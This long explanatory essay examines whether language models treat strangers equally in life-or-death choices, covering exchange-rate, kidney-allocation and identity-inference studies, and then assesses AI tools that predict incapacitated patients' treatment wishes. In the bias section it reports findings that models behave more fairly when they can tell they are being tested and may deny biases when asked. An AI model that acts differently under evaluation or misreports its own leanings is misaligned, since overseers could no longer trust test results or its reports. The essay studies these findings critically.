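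The government's original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), had the same clause on personal characteristics. Both the bill and the act require a car that can't continue legally to bring itself to a safe stop. The bill defined a safe stop as one that protects other road users and third parties as far as possible. The act adds the car's passengers but doesn't put any of these groups first.

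The European Union has since adopted a similar rule in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles and remains in force with later amendments. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, an article from a university law faculty in Slovakia, the regulation requires that cars not discriminate by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. On that reading, a carmaker couldn't get EU approval for a car that spares the young, even to sell it in France, where the Moral Machine found an especially strong preference for sparing them.

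## Do language models treat strangers equally?

A carmaker can follow the German rule on personal characteristics by never giving the car's software anyone's age or sex. Such details are harder to keep from a language model, because a hospital that asks one which patient to treat first will probably paste in the whole file. Nobody has programmed the model's response to each detail in that file. The model learned its responses from huge amounts of text and from people's ratings, so researchers have to test whether it treats strangers equally.

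Two studies of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seem to contradict each other. One reported that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and the other found that it was neutral between people of every nationality it was asked about.

### Exchange rates between lives

The first result comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They never asked GPT-4o how many Americans one Japanese person is worth. They worked it out from simpler questions:

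1. They described outcomes in which a certain number of people from a certain country are saved from a terminal illness.
2. They showed GPT-4o two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, like those in the Moral Machine.
3. They asked again with the options swapped, and recorded how often GPT-4o picked each outcome.
4. They gave every outcome a score, called a utility, chosen so that the scores would predict those picks as well as possible.
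5. For each country, they fitted a curve showing how utility rises with the number of people saved.
6. They worked out how many people from one country have the same utility as a given number from another. The ratio is the exchange rate.

In step 4, each utility has an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%. The curve in step 5 is

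*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *b* is the utility of saving one person from that country, and *a* is how much the number of people matters.

In GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives, Nigerian lives are worth the most, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American lives. The revised version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) adds religion and reports that roughly ten Christian lives are worth one atheist life in the model's rates. Mazeika and his colleagues describe these as deeply ingrained biases and note that GPT-4o may deny having them if asked directly.

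The formula makes the size of these rates hard to interpret. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of Americans that equals one Japanese person is

*N* = exp((*b*(Japan) − *b*(US)) / *a*).

Suppose the two *b* values differ by 0.5. If *a* is 1, one Japanese life equals about 1.6 American lives. If *a* is 0.2, it equals about 12. The preference between countries is the same in both cases, and only the weight given to the number of lives differs. A rate of ten could therefore mean that GPT-4o strongly favours Japanese people, or that it slightly favours them and gives little weight to how many people are saved. These would be different faults in a system that allocates medicine.

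### The same method on newer models

In October 2025, a blogger published results from a similar test on models newer than GPT-4o, and most of them also had unequal rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers implied that one black life was worth eight white lives and one South Asian life was worth eighteen white lives. GPT-5's answers implied nearly equal values for all races except white people, whose lives were worth a twentieth as much as the others. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 were similar to GPT-5's.

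The models also tended to favour women over men. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man about two-thirds as much as a woman, and GPT-5 Mini valued a man less than a quarter as much. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, treated people roughly equally across both race and sex.

This blog post wasn't peer-reviewed, but it suggests that the original result wasn't specific to GPT-4o. It also gives a good reason to doubt that the exchange rates measure how much a model values people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. Both terms refer to the same people, so Haiku can't have a single exchange rate for them. It may be responding to the tone of the words, since writers who use one label usually feel differently about the group from writers who use the other.

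### How much depends on the question

Another critic reran the GPT-4o experiment using the published code and found a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life, fairly close to the original. When the critic reworded each option to include who would die as well as who would be saved, the rate fell to 1.7. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4, and the value of a Nigerian life fell from 1.87 Japanese lives to 1.21.

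This matters, according to the critic, because the original wording may not have implied that the other group wouldn't be saved. The original prompt asks which of two states of the world the model would prefer, which is a bit like asking which of two pieces of news it would rather hear. News that somebody in Nigeria has been cured of malaria is simply good, but the same news from the United States also suggests that malaria may be spreading there. Someone could prefer the Nigerian news while thinking that the two patients' lives matter equally.

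The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world in this way, so different wording could reasonably produce different utilities. That may be right, but it weakens the paper's most alarming claim, because answers that reflect everything the news implies about the world don't show how much a model values a life in itself.

He also said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer, though he gave no figures. He compared the answers given without reasoning to people's snap judgements. The problem could remain even in life-and-death decisions, because a hospital or an army may want an answer in a second and choose a cheap, fast model that doesn't reason first.

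Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made a simpler change by varying whether GPT-4o could answer "No preference". They asked it to rate its preference between every pair of the same eleven countries, in both orders, three times, using a five-point scale with that option in the middle and a four-point scale without it.

GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale, but it again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale. People did much the same in the surveys about self-driving cars.

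Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their four-point scores can't be compared directly with the ten-to-one figure. GPT-4o may also have learned to answer "No preference" when a question is obviously about discrimination, in which case we couldn't infer from that answer how it would behave if it had to pick somebody.

Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial defence of forced choices by arguing that a model can express indifference even when it has to answer "A" or "B". When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000. So "always A" seems to have meant that it had no preference, and averaging over both orders correctly turns this into 50–50. If GPT-4o had been similarly indifferent between nationalities, its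 exchange rates would have been close to 1. They weren't, so it probably does favour some nationalities over others when it has to choose.

Other experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that such leanings are easily changed by how a question is posed. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a separate task, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

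### Who gets the kidney?

Nationality has no obvious bearing on who should be saved, but medical decisions often involve features that arguably do, such as age or health. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and compared the models' answers with choices people had made in earlier studies.

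When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less reliably when the difference was in the number of dependents. People tended to favour the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

The models differed more from people when one consideration had to be weighed against another. In a second experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, who were either 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. All the models agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two. In ranking the middle four, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

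Some models always chose between patients based on a single feature, while people made exceptions. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even if that patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

A third experiment used harder cases, chosen because people disagree about them. The models often went against the majority in these cases. They gave more weight to how many years a patient would gain and how much the patient would work after the transplant, while people cared more about how long the patient had been waiting.

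The models were also much more uniform than people. Across the fourteen pairs in the first experiment, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, while between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's choices went against its own usual answer. This matters if many hospitals use the same model, because a slight preference could then exclude some patients almost every time. Among a thousand close decisions, a patient whom most people would narrowly reject might be chosen about 170 times if different people were deciding, but only two or three times if the most uniform model were.

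#### Would the models toss a coin?

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it fairly regularly, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still far less often than people.

Indecision about who should get a kidney remained uncommon even when the coin-toss option was replaced with wording that might sound less frivolous. The researchers tried "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference to the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

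This seems odd given GPT-4o's perfect neutrality about nationality, since GPT-4o was one of the models in the kidney study. I think there are two likely reasons for the difference. First, most people would say that nationality shouldn't affect who lives, but many would say that age or drinking can, so a model trained on their writing has more basis for choosing between patients. Second, "no preference" is an opinion that leaves the decision to somebody else, while flipping a coin settles who gets the kidney. A model could readily answer "no preference" and still avoid the coin flip, even though a lottery is a respectable way to choose between people with equal claims.

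#### What fine-tuning changed

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models choose more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training an existing model further on examples. The examples were 3,960 decisions by 132 people. They then tested four smaller, openly available models on ten more decisions by each person.

The best of the four models, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of the decisions correctly to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when a coin toss was also an option. A decision tree, a much simpler kind of program, did about as well after learning from the same examples, scoring 78% and 64%.

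None of the four models chose to toss a coin before the training. All of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to toss a coin.

The people in these studies, most of whom came from rich Western countries, preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. Even a model that copied them exactly would therefore treat patients unequally.

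### When the model has to work out who someone is

Most tests of bias state a person's group explicitly, for example by describing someone as a Hispanic woman. In a real file, a model would more often have to infer the group from a name, a clinical history or a turn of phrase. A model might behave well when the group is stated, because explicit labels resemble the fairness tests in its training, but less well when it has to infer the group.

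*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma describes a person and offers two options, one of which is better for that person. The models answered three versions of each dilemma. The first gave no information about the person's identity, the second stated the person's gender and race or religion, and the third required the models to work out those same facts from a logic puzzle, with clues such as "A and C have the same race".

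The researchers counted how often learning the identity changed a model's answer. Compared with the version that named the group, the puzzle raised the rate of changes that hurt the person by 4.4 percentage points, but the rate of changes that helped by only 0.9 points. Failure to solve the puzzles can't explain this, since nearly all the models solved more than 93% of the hardest ones.

The table shows the net result by gender for some of the models. The net result is the rate of changes that helped minus the rate of changes that hurt, in percentage points, so a negative number means that learning the person's gender and race hurt more often than it helped. The average excludes one of the 14 models, which refused to answer most of the questions.

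| Model | Men, named | Men, puzzle | Women, named | Women, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.8 | −6.8 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +8.2 | +5.3 | +13.1 | +10.5 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.8 | −1.1 | +6.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | +13.5 | −3.7 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −5.1 | −16.7 | −6.3 | −16.5 |
| Average of 13 models | +0.5 | −2.7 | +2.8 | −0.9 |

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that much of the models' fairness appears only when they can tell they are being tested. I'm only partly convinced, because the puzzle made the models treat everybody worse. On average, women were 2.3 points ahead of men when the label was visible and 1.8 points ahead when it wasn't, so that gap stayed about the same. The results for race fit the argument somewhat better. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups grew from 4.0 to 5.4 points, mainly because the score for Hispanic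 people fell from about zero to −5.1.

The puzzles may also have changed the models' answers simply because they were hard to solve. Shafiei and colleagues tested this with a version that kept the reasoning but removed the identities. The effort of reasoning explained most of the change for the smaller open models, such as Qwen3 VL 8B, but the missing label seems to have been the main cause for the most advanced models. When they instead replaced the puzzle with first names associated with each group, most models still shifted in the same direction.

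Many of the rates behind the table are uncertain by two to four points, so Grok's switch from favouring men to favouring women could be partly chance. Of the eight groups tested, only women had a shift consistent enough across models to pass the usual statistical test (11 of the 13 models moved against them). With eight groups, there is a reasonable chance that one would pass by luck.

### How these results can all be true

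GPT-4o may have a slight bias towards some nationalities that affects its answer only when nothing else does. In a forced choice between two strangers, nothing else does, so the bias shows up every time. If the model's answers depend little on how many people are saved, the exchange-rate formula turns this slight bias into a large ratio. The bias disappears from the results when "No preference" is an option. It shrinks when the question spells out who dies or the model has time to reason, because both bring in other considerations. On this account, the bias is real, but the ratio of ten to one greatly exaggerates how often it would matter.

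The kidney results come from a different kind of preference. The models favour younger patients and lighter drinkers quite firmly, even when they can toss a coin instead. Whether that is unfair depends on whether age and drinking should affect who gets a kidney, which no experiment on a model can settle.

The third study shows that a person's identity can change the advice a model gives about that person, even when nobody else is competing for the same thing. Because its dilemmas don't involve a choice between strangers, a model could give the same advice whatever the person's identity and still favour one group when two people need the same bed. A model could also change its advice based on identity but favour neither group when choosing who gets the bed.

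None of these experiments shows what a model would do in a hospital. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers, and the questions looked like quiz questions. A real request would come with pages of notes, test results and instructions, any of which might affect the answer more than the small differences in wording that altered the exchange rates.

### What a test would have to include

A hospital that wants to know whether a model would be fair in recommending who gets the last intensive-care bed should test it on realistic patient files, in the form its staff would submit them. The hospital could make copies of each file that differ only in the patient's sex, race or nationality. Some copies should state the feature outright, and others should convey it through a name or a detail in the history.

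A test should give the model the same options it would have in use. If the model can refer close cases to a doctor, the test has to allow that, or it will count biases that would never affect a patient. If the software always produces a ranked list, a test with a neutral option would understate bias, because somebody has to come first and a slight bias could decide who. If the hospital plans to use a fast model that answers immediately, good results from a slower model that reasons first are irrelevant.

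The hospital should also swap the order of the patients and try several wordings. If changing the wording turns a bias against one group into a bias against another, the model is unreliable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is consistently biased against Americans.

Someone also has to decide in advance which differences would count as unfair. Otherwise, almost any difference can be explained away or presented as a scandal afterwards.

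Finally, the test has to include enough patients. If the model wrongly turns down 10% of one group and 12% of another, and each group contains different patients, the hospital would need about 3,800 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using copies of the same files for both groups would reduce that number, possibly by a lot. A test on a hundred patients that finds no bias rules out only very large differences, and a gap of two percentage points would still harm many people if the model advised every hospital in a country.

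## How well can an AI predict from records what a person would want?

The stroke patient's phone holds ten years of messages, and the hospital has her medical file. Software could search both for signs of whether she would want the ventilator. Without it, her daughter would have to make that prediction, so it makes sense to start with how accurate relatives are.

### How often relatives guess right

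To test how well a surrogate can predict a person's wishes, researchers usually ask a competent person what treatment they would want in an imagined emergency. They separately ask the person's surrogate to predict the answer, then compare the two. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

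Later papers describe surrogates as less accurate. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, cite the 2006 review, among other sources, for the claim that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, say surrogates are wrong in a third to a half of cases.

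These descriptions may be compatible. Nearly everyone would want antibiotics for an easily cured infection, so a surrogate can predict that choice without knowing anything about the patient. Surrogates presumably do worse on questions that divide people, which are the ones doctors most need their help with.

Relatives' mistakes may also tend toward prolonging the patient's life. Prince and colleagues report that families often try to do this because they expect too much improvement, because of religious beliefs, or because they would feel guilty about ending the patient's life. Many surrogates also find the decision very distressing. A tool no more accurate than the daughter might therefore still help her if it made her feel less alone with the decision.

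### Predicting from similar people

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a design for a group-based predictor, a tool that predicts a patient's wishes from the surveyed wishes of similar people, in 2014. It would work like this:

1. Researchers ask a large, random sample of the public which treatments they would want in various medical situations.
2. They also record each person's age, sex, insurance status and similar details.
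3. An algorithm works out how these details are related to the answers.
4. When a patient loses capacity, doctors enter her details and her medical situation.
5. The algorithm estimates which treatment she would choose, and how confident it is.

For the stroke patient, the predictor might estimate that 70% of women of her age and background would refuse a ventilator in her condition. It needs only a few facts about her, so it would work even if she had never owned a phone.

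Similar people often want different things, which limits how accurately an algorithm can predict their choices. If 70% of people with the patient's details would refuse a treatment, an algorithm that knows only those details can't be right about more than 70% of them. A larger survey would make the 70% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which patients are in the other 30%.

### Predicting from the patient's own records

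Earp and his colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed the personalised predictor as a way past this limit. It would be a large language model fine-tuned on text that the patient wrote or that describes her. They envisage roughly these steps:

1. Get permission from the patient in advance or, failing that, from her surrogate.
2. Collect her records. These might include her medical file, emails, blog posts, social media activity and purchases.
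3. Fine-tune the model on them, so that its output shifts towards the patterns in her text.
4. Run the most relevant records, such as answers to medical questionnaires, through the training more times than the rest, so that they have more influence.
5. Ask the model about the decision.

The model would predict which treatment the patient would want and how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have. It would also predict how certain she would be about these preferences.

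Prediction is much easier in some versions of the proposal than in others. In one, patients answer questions about hypothetical treatments during a regular check-up. A woman who has answered questions about ventilators has nearly stated her preference, and the model only has to extend it to a slightly different situation. In another, people play a game in which they repeatedly trade one thing they value against another. A model that has only emails and a shopping history must infer almost everything, so good results from the questionnaire version would be little evidence of how well the email version works.

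The model could also use what relatives say about the patient after she loses capacity, or it could be built on a base model trained on surveys of the public. The second option combines the two designs, because the model can fall back on what similar people want when the patient's own records are insufficient.

In 2024, the evidence that an AI could use records to predict a person's preferences was indirect. One language model, fine-tuned on the published papers of three of the researchers behind the proposal, seemed to pick up their style and ways of arguing. Another, fine-tuned on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gave convincingly Dennett-like answers to new questions. But Dennett spent decades publishing his considered views, whereas most people's messages are about everyday matters, such as when they will be home. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments tested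 writing and argument, not medical preferences.

### The Swiss prototype

Georg Starke and colleagues built the first working prototype and reported their results in the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Their models used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped.

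Starke and colleagues trained three models, each with more information than the last. The simple model used demographic data such as age and sex. The clinical model added information a hospital would probably have on file. The personalised model added answers about the person's values and character. According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by a doctor and an AI researcher, the answers covered how much people minded being a burden or dying alone, how often they prayed, and how lonely they were.

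The researchers split the data into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four, so the models were always tested on people they hadn't learned from. Average accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. According to the podcast, the roughly 800 partners were about 58% accurate.

That sounds impressive, but a program could do quite well by giving everyone the same answer. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analysed 1,469 respondents to the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2% wanted resuscitation. If the share was about the same among Starke's participants, the methods compare as follows:

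| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| Asking the partner | About 58% |
| Simple model | Above 60% |
| Always answering "yes" | About 65% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The best model predicted correctly for five or six more people in every hundred than a program that always predicts "yes", which means it made about 16% fewer mistakes.

The partners did worse than "always yes", which seems odd because many of them had lived together for decades. One reason may be that many answered "I don't know". If 15% did so, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong, the partners who gave a definite answer would have been right 58/85 of the time, or 68%, which is about what the 2006 review found. In a hospital, a partner could reasonably admit that they don't know, and doctors could then look for other evidence.

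It is also unclear how much the personal information helped. The podcast gives only rough scores, above 60% for the simple model and above 70% for the personalised one, so the extra data added at most about ten percentage points and possibly much less. Demographic details were the most useful predictors, ahead of both medical history and values. This slightly weakens the case for predicting people's wishes from what makes them different from others of the same age and sex.

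Earp and colleagues describe the Swiss models as an early prototype of something like their own proposal. They note the irony that Starke and his co-author Ralf Jox had earlier doubted that such a system would work soon. But the Swiss models learned from survey answers, not emails, so their results don't show whether ten years of a person's messages would be more useful than a few facts about them.

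### Accurate predictions can lead to worse decisions

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but in the earlier ventilator example, wrongly withholding treatment had a loss of 5 and wrongly giving it a loss of 1. We can apply the same illustrative numbers to resuscitation.

If doctors resuscitate everyone, they wrongly treat the 34.8% who didn't want it, and the expected loss is

0.348 × 1 ≈ 0.35.

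A model with 70.6% accuracy is wrong about 29.4% of patients. If half of its mistakes are in each direction, and doctors always follow it, the expected loss is

0.147 × 5 + 0.147 × 1 ≈ 0.88.

The model is right more often than a policy of resuscitating everyone, but following it does more than twice as much harm. To do better than that policy, it would have to wrongly recommend withholding treatment from fewer than about 1.4% of patients.

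Measuring accuracy can also make useful records look useless. In the earlier example, records sorted patients into a group in which 10% wanted the ventilator and another in which 50% did. Guessing "no" for the first group is right 90% of the time, and either guess for the second is right 50% of the time, which makes 70% overall. But guessing "no" for everyone is also right 70% of the time, because 30% of all the patients wanted the ventilator. The records didn't improve accuracy, but using them to set the default cut the expected loss from 0.7 to 0.5.

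A good tool would therefore report a probability rather than a yes or no, so that doctors could compare it with the threshold of one in six. The probabilities would also have to be accurate, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% chance of wanting treatment really did want it. The probability that a patient would want treatment is different from how certain the patient would be. A model could put the chance that a woman would refuse a ventilator near 50%, but also give a high probability that she would have a firm view either way.

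### Simulated people outside medicine

Better evidence about what language models can learn from a person's own words comes from outside medicine. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview about a thousand Americans for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a well-known social survey as that person. The participants took the same survey themselves, and again two weeks later.

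Defenders of the personalised predictor often cite the result as 85% accuracy, but that number needs some unpacking. The simulations matched people's actual answers about 69% of the time. The people matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, and

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85.

The simulations predicted people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did. This is a fair way to score them, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that changes within two weeks. But it doesn't mean that the simulation of a given patient would be right 85% of the time. Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews added about 14 percentage points, much less than the 85% figure might suggest.

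Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that this study didn't use fine-tuning. The model had the whole interview in its context when it answered. Marchegiani thinks that a fine-tuned model, which can no longer consult the interview, would almost certainly do worse. That seems likely for specific facts, but it is a prediction rather than a result.

A two-hour interview is also unusually good material. The interviewer can ask about a person's life, beliefs and worries, and follow up on vague answers. No one interviewed the stroke patient this way, and her messages cover whatever she happened to discuss with her friends.

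In a larger test published in 2025, a team at Columbia University built "digital twins", language models given detailed information about particular Americans, and compared them with the real people in 19 studies on many subjects. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but models given only people's demographic details did just as well by that measure. The detailed information did help the twins capture how people differed from one another, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was still only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

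High accuracy and a low correlation can occur together because people often give similar answers. If nearly everyone rates a product 4 out of 5, a twin that always says 4 will rarely be far off, but it can't identify the person who hates the product. Similarly, a doctor who already knows what most patients want needs a tool that can identify the patients who want something else.

### From survey answers to real emergencies

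Even a perfect prediction of someone's survey answer might be a poor guide to what they would want in an emergency, because many people in the Swiss survey misunderstood what they were choosing. For a 70-year-old in Switzerland whose heart stops outside a hospital, the chance of surviving CPR and leaving hospital is below 8%. Only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, up to 25%.

Meier and colleagues found that people who chose the correct range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after allowing for differences such as age, education and health. This doesn't prove that learning the odds would change anyone's mind, because people who know them may differ in other ways. But in several earlier studies, doctors told patients the odds before asking whether they wanted CPR, and most said no.

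So a model trained on the survey may accurately predict the stroke patient's stated preference, "yes", but not her idealised preference, the "no" she would have given if she had understood the odds. Training the model on more people wouldn't solve this if most of them also misunderstood the odds.

The wording of the survey may also have affected people's answers. It asked whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart or breathing stopped. It didn't mention comfort care, and Meier and colleagues suspect that some people chose CPR because they thought they would otherwise be abandoned.

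Other surveys have produced different majorities. In a study covered by Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation*, 80% of respondents wanted resuscitation, and their estimate of the chances of survival was the best predictor of their answer. A program that always predicted "yes" would have scored 80% there, well above what Starke's best model scored on its own data. But in *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, a national survey, 54.6% of the professionals said they would not want resuscitation. What they had seen at work may have influenced them, though they probably also differ from the public in age and health.

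Records of real decisions have different problems from surveys. In a BMJ blog post, researchers who wanted to build a tool for resuscitation decisions describe how hard it was to choose what it should predict. It could predict the resuscitation instruction in a patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted there, the one the patient and doctor would have agreed on, or whether staff would perform CPR. Hospitals have plenty of data on recorded instructions and on whether staff performed CPR. But a tool trained on that data would learn what doctors do, including times when they ignored a patient's wishes or never asked about them.

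### Wishes that change

Prince and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 70% of end-of-life preferences stay the same over time, even among patients with advance directives. Old records may therefore describe a wish the patient no longer held when she had her stroke.

Suppose that software correctly identifies 90% of people's past wishes on a yes-or-no question, and that 30% of people have since changed their minds. It will be right about someone's latest wish if it identified the old one correctly and they kept it, or if it got the old one wrong and they changed their mind. If its errors are unrelated to who changes, the software is right

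0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

of the time. That is about as good as saying "yes" to everyone in the Swiss survey.

Changes of mind can also make advance directives and relatives' memories outdated, so they don't justify preferring those sources to software. Software should give recent records more weight, but a fine-tuned model won't do this by itself. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude material that no longer reflects their views, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago. This would help people careful enough to do it in time, but they are also the most likely to have written an advance directive.

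### Posts written for an audience

People also adjust what they write to suit their readers. Someone may post cheerfully about fighting an illness to reassure her children, and tell only one friend that she no longer wants to fight it. Marchegiani imagines a woman, Alice, who has come to doubt her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. She keeps repeating the teaching to her family because she fears their judgment, so most of her messages on the subject express a view she no longer holds.

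Much of what people communicate never becomes text. Marchegiani mentions an objection by Rzepiński and colleagues that tone of voice, gestures and facial expressions can reveal a person's preferences. If the stroke patient had gone quiet whenever nursing homes came up, her daughter would probably have noticed, but the patient's phone would have no record of it.

### Who gets the worst predictions?

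Suppose that nine in ten patients belong to a group in which 70% want resuscitation, and the rest belong to a religious minority in which only 20% do. A program that always says "yes" is right

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

of the time, which looks much like the result for the Swiss survey. But it is wrong about 80% of the minority.

A personalised predictor ought to avoid this by using each patient's own records, but it may not if a patient has few records. Marchegiani points out that the base model then fills the gaps with patterns from its original training data, which doesn't represent all cultures well. According to Earp and colleagues, Li and colleagues suggest that developers adapt the models to Chinese medicine and culture before using them in China. The Columbia team found that their digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political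 views. If medical predictors had the same weakness, they would be least accurate for patients whose wishes doctors may already be more likely to misjudge.

### Predictions that nobody can check

If the stroke patient never recovers, nobody can check the software's prediction of what she would want. Earp and colleagues argue that nobody can check her daughter's prediction either. They think the best response is to compare the available methods as fairly as possible.

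One way to test such predictions is to compare how well software and surrogates predict what competent people say they would want in imagined situations, as the Swiss team did. Another is to ask patients about their wishes shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover it. Researchers could then check predictions based only on older records against these answers.

The second test is more realistic, but it would still leave out many of the patients who matter most. People who recover are likely to have been less ill than those who don't, so a tool could do well among them and badly among patients who die.

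Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, suggest starting with the easier problem of predicting how patients feel about the results of an operation. These patients can report how they feel, so researchers can check the software's predictions. If the predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the software with unconscious patients. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, though a patient's satisfaction with a new knee is very different from her view of life on a ventilator.

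The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that language models' sensitivity to wording makes it hard to know which answer is a model's real prediction. If polite wording produces "she would refuse" and blunt wording produces "she would accept", a doctor could get either answer without realising that the wording determined it. Earp and colleagues hope to reduce the problem by testing many wordings and combining the answers. That could make the predictions more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

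### Is a personalised predictor either unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani argues that better testing and more data wouldn't make the personalised predictor useful. If the patient's records contain evidence about the decision, the family and doctors should read it themselves, so the predictor is unnecessary. If the records contain no such evidence, the predictor has no personal evidence to use, so it is unhelpful.

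Suppose Alice messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being kept alive by a machine, paralysed and brain-damaged, and a month later a car crash left her in that state. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But the original message would be more useful than the prediction, because fine-tuning loses most of the context. Her family could see from the message that it was recent, that she was writing to someone she trusted, and that she meant it seriously.

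Now suppose Alice never wrote anything relevant. The model will still produce an answer, based on patterns it learned from other people. If people who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films happened to refuse life support more often, it might predict that Alice would refuse because she does both. This is a group-based prediction, and probably a bad one, but her family may think it reflects something she said, especially if the model writes in her style. They couldn't check, because there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to particular messages.

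The most realistic case is probably that Alice has expressed conflicting views. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce whichever view appears most often, so years of messages defending her church's teaching would outweigh a few recent doubts. Training more heavily on important sources wouldn't help, since she expressed both views in private conversations with people close to her. And anyone who knew which messages were important could read them instead of training a model on them.

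#### The alternative

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search a patient's records and quote what it found. It would use vector search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a question even if they share few of its words. The family would see the quotations sorted into those for and against treatment, with the date and source of each. The family and doctors would then decide what the quotations meant.

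This would be easier to check than a prediction, and the software could report when it found nothing relevant. But it would expose more of the patient's private life, because relatives would read her actual words, including things she had deliberately kept from them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person with a duty of confidentiality could review the results first. The software could also miss important messages, and it might leave a distressed family with conflicting quotations and no idea what to do.

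#### How defenders could reply

The argument works well when there is one decisive message, or none, but much of what we know about other people is suggestive without being decisive. The stroke patient may never have mentioned ventilators, but she may have complained a hundred times about relying on others, turned down help after an operation, and given up a hobby as soon as she needed help with it. None of this settles whether she would want a ventilator, and a search for messages about ventilators might not find it. Together, though, these details are evidence about her in particular, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative reading extracts.

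Marchegiani could answer that this is just another statistical correlation, because the model would have to learn from other people that someone who hates relying on others tends to refuse ventilators. But the daughter would also have to rely on what she knows about people in general to get from her mother's behaviour to a decision her mother never discussed.

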